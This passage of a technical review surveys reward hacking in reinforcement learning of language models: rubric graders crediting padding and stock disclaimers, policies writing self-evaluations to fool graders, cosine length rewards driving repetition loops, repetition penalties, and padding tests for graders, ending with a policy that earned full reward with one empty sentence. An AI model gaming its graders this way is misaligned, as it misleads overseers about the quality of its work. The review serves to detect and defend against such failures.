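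| Quality, rated without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The LLM judges preferred the shorter responses, although such judges often favour longer ones. Their instructions encouraged this preference, since they had to rate conciseness and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The researchers had checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria against those of medical and science experts, but no people made the overall comparison.

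Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria in the rubrics explains the result. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows how often responses met each kind of criterion before and after training, with the criteria that reward presence in the first five rows.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
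| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers improved the most, probably because one stock sentence of filler can meet the criterion on almost any medical question. They account for about a fifth of the total gain in rubric score, although they carry only a twelfth of the weight.

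However, specific statements account for nearly half of the gain, and a new statement is not padding in the sense used here. The longer answers contained more claims, including more wrong ones. For a given question, responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of wrong claims hardly changed. So the policy was mostly making more claims at about the same error rate, with some boilerplate added.

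Responses still became longer and worse with a better grader, but by less. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker grader and 2.8 times with the better one. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and 0.95 with the better one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Those rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. Responses grew only 1.7 times longer and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, which the researchers consider consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But they tested the same policy as before, which had never trained on the HealthBench rubrics, so the smaller growth in length must come from the different questions. Testing the explanation properly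 would require training one policy on the original rubrics and another on rubrics with more weight on faults, which the researchers leave for later work.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't say

A grader can also mark a criterion as met when it isn't. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues regraded the responses every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

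Across all four runs, they found 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit and had a language model sort them by cause:

| Why the grader was wrong | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| The criterion required several things and the response gave only some | 33% |
| The response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim | 21% |
| The grader inferred a statement that the response never made | 18% |
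| The response made the claim without the required reason or contrast | 17% |
| The response named a related but different idea | 8% |
| The response listed too few items | 3% |

The small share in the last row suggests that a policy gains little by passing off a short list as a long one. The second and third rows matter more for padding because they leave room for a response that only claims to have covered something. An answer could end with "This response has explained the causes, covered the main risks and used plain language", and a careless grader might credit all three claims.

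Policies have learned to do something similar. *AdvancedIF*, a 2025 paper cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, found that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. The paper's remedy was to add criteria that penalize such tricks. Yang and colleagues object that someone has to write these criteria.

Another remedy is to make the grader quote the words that meet each criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the grader had to explain every verdict but did not have to quote the text. Requiring quotations would probably prevent most cases of inferred statements, since the grader would have nothing to quote. It should also catch many half-met criteria if the grader needs a quotation for each part. For claimed compliance, the instructions would have to add that announcing content doesn't count as providing it. Ordinary filler would still earn points, because the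 grader can quote a stock disclaimer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked, while the weaker grader's own score kept rising to the end. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training. But it only detects errors in applying the rubric. With the better grader, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

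### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues tried to make tricks that exploit rubrics harder to learn by using rubric dropout, which removes a random part of every rubric at each training step but keeps at least three criteria. The grader uses the same shortened rubric for all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

GPT-4o-mini graded models of up to 8 billion parameters during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded them on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but contained little information. In science, every late response reached the length limit.

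The table gives the stronger judge's average score for the largest policy between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Policies trained with dropout also wrote more varied text, although variety is only an indirect sign of less padding.

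The decline may have continued because dropping criteria at random doesn't change the average reward for a stock sentence. If the grader drops five criteria at random from the earlier ten-criterion rubric, a stock sentence that meets one criterion earns 0.2 when that criterion stays and nothing when it goes, which averages 0.1, the same as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that dropout changes only the scale of the average incentive and works by adding noise. Their intuition is that the noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. But a policy trained on many prompts can average out much of the noise, especially for a trick that works on all of them.

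A variant called block dropout removes near-duplicate criteria together. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed independently, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the same boilerplate still scores points the other 75%. Removing them together raises the chance of it scoring nothing to 50%. Block dropout further improved scores from the stronger judge at every model size.

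Of the remedies described here, only a penalty for padding removes the incentive to add filler that meets a criterion, and only when the penalty is larger than the points the filler gains. Requiring quotations counters empty claims of compliance, and dropout mainly delays the problem.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories and counted repeated n-grams before and after training. With an ordinary rubric reward, where a judge reads all the criteria and gives one score, repetition increased. With their own method, it fell well below the starting level.

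| Model | Repetition score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 11.51 |
| Trained with an ordinary rubric reward | 13.58 |
| Trained with a rubric curriculum | 7.52 |

The new method differs from the ordinary one in two ways. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Second, training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on one criterion alone, performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

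None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition, so it dropped without a direct penalty. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Constantly changing the target may give the policy too little time to perfect any one trick.

The repetition scores don't show which of the two changes helped, because Motwani and colleagues report them for only these three models. Comparing stories in pairs doesn't remove the incentive to pad. If the judge slightly prefers a padded story to a plain one, the padded story wins, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

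## Rewards for length, and penalties for repetition

Some training rewards depend on length by design, because models often solve hard problems better when they write out more reasoning. If the reward also rises as a wrong answer gets longer, a policy can increase its reward by repeating itself. A penalty for repeated text can stop the repetition, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad, and a badly chosen penalty lowers accuracy.

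### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating a larger model. When only correct answers earned a reward, responses kept growing until they hit the length limit, and accuracy fell because many never reached an answer.

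The researchers therefore designed a reward that depends on length as well as correctness. Correct answers always beat wrong ones, and short correct answers beat long ones. For wrong answers the order is reversed, so that the model keeps thinking when it hasn't found a solution. The reward follows half a cosine wave from r₀, its value for an empty response, to r₁, its value at the limit:

reward = r₁ + ½ × (r₀ − r₁) × (1 + cos(π × length ÷ limit))

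In most runs, r₀ was 2 and r₁ was 1 for correct answers, and r₀ was −10 and r₁ was 0 for wrong answers. A response that reached the limit, usually 14,336 tokens, scored −10.

| Length as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

A wrong answer gains 7.1 points when it grows from 25% to 75% of the length limit, while a correct answer loses only 0.7. The gain is ten times the loss at every length below the limit. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%, assuming that padding doesn't change that chance. On a question the model can't solve, a response earns the most reward by stopping just short of the limit.

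### What the policy learned

At first, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy steadier than the simple reward did, and test scores improved. With more training, however, the policy began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively" also appeared less often in its reasoning, which suggests that it explored fewer alternatives. This is a crude measure, since a policy can change its approach without using that word.

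Yeo and colleagues noticed that the pressure to write more was greatest when training accuracy was low, and that these runs needed a stronger repetition penalty. The 91% threshold may explain this, because a policy that is right less often faces more questions on which padding increases its reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, attributes this kind of repetition to rewards for surface features combined with a weak KL penalty, and recommends a β of at least 0.005. But Yeo and colleagues' policy learned to repeat itself with β at 0.01, and the collapse Gao and colleagues recorded under summed step scores happened at 0.1. Keeping β above 0.005 therefore does not reliably prevent these failures, though a stronger KL penalty may help.

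### Penalizing the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues' remedy was a short program that checks every run of N tokens in the response, starting at the beginning and moving forward one token at a time. If the same run has appeared before, the program gives each token in the current run a penalty, P. They set N to 40 and P to −0.05.

With N at 3 and words as tokens, the text "the cat sat the cat sat" contains four three-word runs. Only the last, "the cat sat", has appeared before, so the last three words get −0.05 each and the first three get no penalty. With a third copy of the phrase, six words would get the penalty. A word that belongs to several repeated runs still gets only −0.05.

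When N is 40, a short loop is not penalized at first. A repeated 12-token sentence must reach 52 tokens in total before any 40-token run occurs twice. From then on, the penalty applies to every token after the first copy of the sentence.

The researchers found that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than penalizing the whole response. A penalty on the whole response lowers the credit of every token, including sound reasoning written before the loop began. The policy can learn where it went wrong when the penalty falls on particular tokens.

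They don't report figures for that comparison, but they did vary the discount factor, which controls how far back a penalty reaches. At 0.99, a penalty has 37% of its value a hundred tokens earlier and less than 1% five hundred tokens earlier. At 1, every earlier token receives the full penalty, much as it would under a single deduction. Average accuracy over four tests was 30.2% with a factor of 1. It rose slightly to 31.3% with 0.999, but fell to 29.9% with 0.99, where the penalty was most concentrated on nearby tokens.

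The size of the penalty may explain that. At 0.99, the penalties in a loop add up to at most 5 points for the token that starts it. A wrong answer can gain 7.1 points by growing from 25% to 75% of the limit, so looping could still raise the total reward. At 0.999, the penalties can add up to 50 points.

When the correctness reward and the repetition penalty both had a discount factor of 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% that the model scored before reinforcement learning. The policy had learned to abandon any approach that didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave the two rewards separate discount factors, with a higher one for correctness. With the repetition penalty, the policy scored higher on the tests and wrote shorter responses than with the cosine reward alone.

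### A penalty that lowered accuracy

To shorten reasoning, *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) rewarded a correct answer for being shorter than the shortest correct answer the model had so far given to the same problem. In a side experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers also subtracted the share of a response's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token runs from the reward, with a weight of 1.0.

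| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 → 404 |
| MATH-500 | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 → 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 → 6,996 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer runs and a smaller weight.

Ordinary algebra often repeats three-token runs. An example is the solution "2x + 3 = 11, 2x + 3 − 3 = 11 − 3, 2x = 8, x = 4". If "2x" and every other number, letter and sign count as one token each, and commas don't count, later copies of three-token runs cover 6 of the 20 tokens. The penalty is therefore at least 0.30, although the solution has no padding. It would be zero if the penalty counted repeated 40-token runs instead.

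A deduction of that size matters because HAPO's other rewards can leave a correct answer only slightly ahead of a wrong one. A long correct answer can score as little as 0.3, while a short wrong one scores 0. If half the tokens in that correct answer fall in repeated runs, its score drops to −0.2, and a wrong answer with few repeats can outscore it.

A length or repetition penalty can make group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that HAPO used, discourage a correct answer even when that answer still outscores every wrong one. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with a length penalty. Three of six responses are correct, and the penalty cuts their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The last of these now scores below the group's average, so its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17 and training discourages it.

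A smaller weight might not have helped much. Huang and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem, so dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1 however small the difference in reward. When they reduced the weight of their length reward from 1.0 to 0.5 and then 0.1, average accuracy fell slightly instead of recovering. Longer runs seem more likely to help.

The penalty also had less repetition to fix, because HAPO already favoured short answers and so gave its policy little incentive to loop. The cosine reward, by contrast, rewarded length on every question the policy was likely to get wrong.

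### A length reward that didn't lead to loops

Xin and colleagues trained models without checking whether answers were correct. A response earned 1 point for putting valid mathematics in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer, and up to 1 more for its length. The length reward peaked at half the 3,072-token limit and fell to −1 at the limit. This scheme looks easy to exploit. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for approaching a set length can fill the space with repetition.

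Repetition was high at the start, mainly because the model repeated the answer box, but it fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. The main 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for the same model trained on correct answers.

The length reward probably didn't cause the fall in repetition, because repetition fell similarly in the run that rewarded only correct answers. One likely reason repetition didn't return is that the length reward peaked at 1,536 tokens, which a policy can reach with ordinary reasoning. The cosine reward kept rewarding longer wrong answers almost up to 14,336 tokens. When Xin and colleagues tried a reward that rose in proportion to length, 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by step 54.

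The run may also have been too short for the problem to develop. It produced about 100,000 responses in its first 100 steps, while Yeo and colleagues' longest runs, judging by their settings, produced about 960,000. The researchers' measure of repetition also would not detect restatement. They acknowledge that some responses repeated phrases, possibly to exploit the length reward.

Models don't always stop repeating boxed answers. *ROSS* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, wrote at least five boxed answers in 84.5% of its responses and averaged 628 per response. In some of these responses, the model had already derived the correct answer, so a grader that checks only the answer would not penalize them. Further training on selected parts of the model's own output cut the share of responses with at least five boxed answers to 21.5%.

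### How newer penalties treat a correct answer

Later training recipes differ in how much reward a correct but repetitive answer keeps. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) combines a length-based cosine reward with a light penalty on five-word runs that occur more than five times. Correctness has a weight of 8/13 and repetition 1/13. Among complete answers, correctness adds at least 0.62 points and a loop of five or more words subtracts at most 0.08, so a repetitive correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one. The cosine reward is also safer than Yeo and colleagues' version, because lengthening a wrong answer past 3,702 tokens doesn't raise its score.

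*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) multiplies the answer reward by 0.1 when it detects repetition. A repetitive correct answer keeps a tenth of its reward, but the penalty has no effect on a wrong answer that earns 0. The penalty for loops in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* has a similar gap because it can't take the reward below 0.

The strictest rule, in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), gives a repetitive response no reward even if its answer is correct. The detector uses data compression, which stores repeated text in very little space, so a passage that compresses unusually well given the text before it is probably a copy. In Cheng and colleagues' run, however, giving correct but repetitive responses a score of 0 hardly helped, because the policy switched to near-synonyms.

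*OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains models to detect forged images and text, still subtracts up to 1 point for three-token runs that repeat anywhere in a response. *ReasonXL* (2026) penalizes runs of one to five tokens only when they repeat back to back, a check that would miss equations that recur a few lines apart. It also penalizes single tokens that make up more than 15% of the text and strings of identical characters. Its repetition penalty has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for accuracy.

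*ShortOPD* (2026) narrows the search further, to cycles of one to ten tokens in the last 512 tokens of a response. A repetitive table in the middle doesn't trigger its detector, but the detector also misses loops that are followed by a clean ending and loops that repeat a whole paragraph.

### Rules for responses that run too long

A response stuck in a loop often never ends, so developers can also penalize responses that reach the length limit. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty starts shortly before the limit and grows steadily. Correct answers to hard problems get a weaker penalty, while responses cut off at the limit always get the full one. This discourages endless loops without counting repeated words, but it doesn't penalize padding in a response that ends before the penalty starts.

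Leaving cut-off responses out of training, instead of penalizing them, removes the signal that discourages them. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that doing so led to more truncated, repetitive outputs, so the researchers kept these responses in training and gave them a negative reward.

A penalty also has no effect on loops that never occur during training. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes a model that transcribes documents and sometimes ran on to its limit. Sampling with more randomness made these runaway responses rarer. In early runs at a high setting, training saw few of them, and the model looped as much as before when it always chose the likeliest next token. The researchers chose a lower setting so that some runaway responses would appear in training. (Other settings differed between the runs too, so the comparison isn't clean.)

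### What penalties cost and what they miss

The case for a repetition penalty is strongest for loops, because a short program can find every exact copy with very little computation and without relying on another model's judgment. The penalty can also help with loops that no grader caused. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if a 30-token run appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely next token, one small model looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems, compared with 4% for the larger model it had learned from. The researchers attribute this to imperfect learning. If a model can't work out the next useful step, they argue, restating a known fact becomes the most likely continuation. Correcting the reward wouldn't necessarily remove that tendency.

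But legitimate text repeats too, especially code and structured data. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) shows how penalizing repetition can damage such text, using a rule called DRY that acts while a model is writing, not during training. DRY makes a token less likely if it would extend a repeated stretch, but it restarts its matching at certain symbols. Removing those exceptions eliminated all detected loops, but it also cut the share of valid JSON, a data format that reuses the same labels and punctuation, from 31.1% to 17.8% for one model and from 26.7% to 11.1% for another. A training penalty with no exceptions could teach a policy to avoid the same necessary repetition.

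A larger gap is that n-gram counters miss restatement in different words. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, grouped a model's sentences by their internal representations and found that the reasoning starts to circle through the same meanings before it repeats the same words. The model may therefore have been repeating ideas for some time before an n-gram counter detects a loop. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tries to catch this earlier by comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalizing those that add little. It also applies an n-gram penalty, but only above a threshold. A similarity check can catch paraphrases, but it may also penalize a model for checking its own calculation, since a good check often resembles the original step.

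Adding an n-gram penalty also doesn't fix the underlying fault in the cosine reward, which still gives long wrong answers a higher score than short ones. The policy can therefore switch from loops to restatement or filler and keep the gain. Capping the reward for long wrong answers, as the Phi-4 recipe does, means that no kind of padding can raise the score beyond the cap. Changing the reward can also reduce repetition without any penalty, as it did in the story-writing experiment by Motwani and colleagues.

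## Building a padding test and reading its results

A developer can look for many of these faults before training by padding finished responses and rescoring them with the grader. The scoring takes little compute. The harder work is making sure that the padding adds no content and examining more than the average result.

### Choosing and padding the responses

A padding test should start with about 200 responses to the kind of prompts that training will use, spread evenly from poor to excellent. A score near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so a test built only on good responses could miss a grader that gives bad responses too much credit for padding. Some of the responses should come from the policy, because training will start from the way it already writes.

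The next step is to make padded copies of each response, using every kind of padding at several lengths. Five kinds at 25%, 100% and 300% extra words give 15 copies per response, or 3,000 for 200 responses. Several lengths are needed because an effect can change direction as the padding grows. One version of BARTScore, for example, gave looped text lower scores when the loop had 10 copies of the repeated text and higher scores when it had 20. At each length, every kind of padding should add the same number of words. The position of the padding should also vary, since some graders give too much weight to the end of a response.

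A short program can produce loops, duplicates and pasted text. Restatement and filler usually require a language model, which may add real content or ignore the requested length, as happened in Soumik's experiment. So someone should read a sample of the padded copies and check that the reader would lose nothing if the new text were deleted.

### Padding one response or both

A padding test measures score inflation by comparing a response with a padded copy of it. If the grader scores one response at a time, the inflation is the padded copy's score minus the original's. If the judge compares two responses, the tester shows it the original and the padded copy in both orders and counts how often it picks the copy.

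A comparative judge can easily spot padding when it sees a response beside its padded copy, so it also needs a harder test. This can be done by padding the worse of two different responses and counting how often the judge then ranks it above the better one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which GPT-4o lengthens only the rejected response, by about 50%. GPT-4o's instructions allow redundant phrasing and examples that restate existing points, but no new facts or arguments.

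Padding both responses tests whether the grader's ranking stays the same, which matters when a developer uses the grader to pick the best of several finished responses. Like reWordBench, this test can't show whether padding inflates scores, because both scores may rise together.

### Controls

A grader that ignores most of a response will easily pass a padding test. Controls can rule out this and other reasons a result might be misleading.

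| Control | Expected result | Problem if the result differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score the same response again | Same score | The grader is noisy |
| Add a correct and useful fact that was missing | Score rises | The grader can't detect real improvement |
| Cut off the second half | Score falls | The policy could gain by writing less |
| Retract the answer in the last line | Score falls | The grader may not be reading to the end |
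| Pair the response with a different question | Score falls sharply | The grader may be judging style alone |

The test includes a retraction because many graders accept only a limited number of tokens, and the software around them may drop the rest without warning. If the padding falls past the limit, both versions get the same score and the grader looks robust. If the padding comes first, it can push the real answer past the limit, and the score then falls because the answer was cut off, not because of how the grader handles padding. The tester should also log how many tokens reach the grader.

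*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of such a false pass from tests of rule-based graders. A program for checking structured data got a seemingly perfect result, accepting none of 80 faulty inputs, but it could not parse any of them and so never checked their content.

### What to report

The basic measurement is the change in each response's score:

change = score of the padded copy − score of the original

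The table shows what to report for each kind and length of padding, with invented results for 200 responses scored from 1 to 5. The original scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the changes in score after padding have a standard deviation of 0.10. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Quantity | Calculation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean change | Average of the changes | −0.14 (−0.15 to −0.13) |
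| Standardized effect | Mean change ÷ standard deviation of the original scores | −0.14 (−0.16 to −0.12) |
| Share inflated | Responses whose score rose ÷ all responses | 8% (5% to 13%) |
| Largest gain | Biggest single rise | +0.13 |
| Ranking changes | Pairs that switch order when both are padded ÷ all pairs (here 100) | 4% (2% to 10%) |

Some researchers standardize by the standard deviation of the changes instead. In this example, that would turn an effect of −0.14 into −1.4, so testers have to report which method they used. They also have to report the number of responses they tried alongside the largest gain, because that gain tends to grow with the number of responses.

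Noise can make padding seem to raise scores more often than it does. If 8% of responses score higher after padding, but 6% also score higher when rescored unchanged, the 8% is weak evidence of a fault. The tester should therefore repeat the scoring several times for each response that gained from padding and count only the gains that recur.

Published averages can conceal many inflated responses. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o make the steps of mathematical solutions wordier without changing the mathematics. One process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, lowered its scores by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A second, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, lowered them by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Both averages are half a standard deviation below zero. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 31% of the solutions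 would have scored higher after the padding, although the gains would mostly be tiny. (The published figures are heavily rounded, so this is a rough estimate.)

### How a good average hides a usable fault

In the invented example, padding slightly lowers the mean score but inflates the scores of 8% of responses. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs used 16 responses per question. Suppose a policy in training tries 16 padded versions of an answer, and each independently has an 8% chance of getting an inflated score.

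chance that at least one is inflated = 1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 74%

The test's estimate of the share of versions that gain score has a margin of error, so the chance that at least one of 16 gains is also uncertain. That chance is 56% if the true share is 5%, and 89% if it is 13%. If the score changes follow a normal distribution, the best of the 16 versions gains about 0.04 on average, even though a typical version loses 0.14.

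The 16 versions may not be independent. At the other extreme, padding always works on 8% of questions and never on the rest, so 16 attempts are no better than one, but the policy can still earn extra reward on those questions. Padding each response in several ways shows whether the results are closer to this extreme or to independence.

A policy also has to be able to learn what the inflated versions have in common. If they share nothing, a policy that pads more will lose 0.14 on average and should learn to stop. If most of them end with the same disclaimer, the policy can learn to add that disclaimer and leave out the rest of the padding. The tester should therefore read the inflated responses, guess which feature is responsible, and test it on a new set of responses.

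### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organization RAND that automates much of this work for LLM judges. The tool loads a set of responses into a common format, and a language model writes altered versions of them. Another model can check these versions, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The tool then runs the judge on the altered versions and calculates how often the judge gives the expected score.

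For the length test, the language model writes a longer version of each response with more explanation, and a shorter version with the same facts. The judge should give both versions the same score as the original. Other tests change the layout, paraphrase the text, or submit the same response repeatedly to measure noise.

The researchers tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over all four. PERSUADE contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. FORTRESS and HarmBench mostly require a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful.

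| Test set | Longer version | Shorter version | Unchanged, submitted repeatedly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE | 42.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| FORTRESS | 65.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench | 76.7% | not reported | 68.2% |

The judges did poorly on longer versions of the essays but even worse on unchanged ones, so their poor results on the longer versions are not evidence of length bias. The same is true of HarmBench. Lengthening seemed to reduce accuracy only on FORTRESS. However, each test used about ten responses, and a judge that gets seven out of ten right could have a true accuracy from about 40% to 89%.

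Agreement with an expected score also doesn't show whether padding raised or lowered the judge's score. A judge that lowers a padded essay's score by a point fails just as one that raises it by a point does. A judge that gives a 3 when the expected score is 4 may have given the essay a 3 before the padding too. Storing the judge's scores for both versions and subtracting the original's score from the padded version's would make this a test of score inflation.

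### CALM

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in LLM judges. In its "attack-and-detect" method, the judge first picks the better of two answers. The attack then alters one answer or the judge's instructions, and a changed verdict reveals the bias. For the verbosity test, GPT-4o lengthens one answer without adding new content.

CALM reports two rates. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the attack. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge sees the same pair twice with no attack, so it measures noise. The table gives both for 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions.

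| Judge | Robustness to verbosity | Consistency with no change | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

Lengthening an answer changed more verdicts than noise did for all six judges, and with 500 pairs, most of these differences are convincing. Some judges favored the longer answers and others favored the shorter ones, so a low robustness rate doesn't necessarily mean that padding helps an answer.

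A high rate doesn't rule out inflation either. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a relatively good answer and a worse one for each pair, so padding had to close a gap in quality to change the verdict. They suspect these gaps explain why biases generally had less effect here than on pairs of more similar answers. In training, where responses to a prompt are often about equally good, a much smaller gain from padding can matter. The judges are also all old models, so the figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current judges.

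### A composite score that misses padding

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges by damaging a good response and checking whether they still prefer the original. Some damaged versions contain repeated sentences, while others have deleted sentences or changed numbers. The judge sees each pair in both orders. A version for AI agents adds redundant steps to a record of the agent's actions.

KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten responses in each of four languages. The judge chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 judgments in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Because each figure is based on only ten responses, the difference between the languages may be due to chance.

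The suite combines its measurements into a reliability score, and Hindi scored highest of the four languages even though the judge chose padded copies most often there. The formula explains how this could happen. If v is the share of padded copies that the judge prefers, the score includes this factor:

1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)

The factor is 1 whenever v is 0.5 or less, so a judge that prefers the padded copy half the time is not penalized. The padded copy should almost never win, so this threshold is too high. It would make sense if the two responses were equally good.

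### Searching for inflating text automatically

Fixed suites contain only the edits their designers thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes an alternative called REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for responses it misjudges. REFORM found failures more effectively than random changes or prompts that asked for particular attributes.

Other methods look for patterns first and then test them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes 50 pairs of responses and proposes reasons for the reward model's preferences. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if people preferred the other response and edits to the responses confirm that the reason affects the scores. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search of RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences, that found length and formatting patterns without being told to look for them. The search examined the preference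 labels, not a reward model, so it shows which shortcuts are available to a grader but not which ones a particular grader uses.

Testers who can see a grader's internal calculations can search more aggressively. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the score, to find 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On eight problems not used in the search, these tokens raised the average score given by a small Skywork model from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same method barely raised the scores given by the larger Skywork model and lowered those given by the Qwen model.

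### Does a passed test make training safe?

A grader that passes the test may still cause a policy trained against it to collapse into padding. Ruling this out requires three doubtful assumptions: that the test covers whatever the policy will find, that small gains do not add up, and that the grader behaves the same on text far from its training data.

A reward model can do well on padding tests and still be exploited in training. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model barely reacted to wordiness and resisted the gradient search. The researchers then used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on hard competition problems. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

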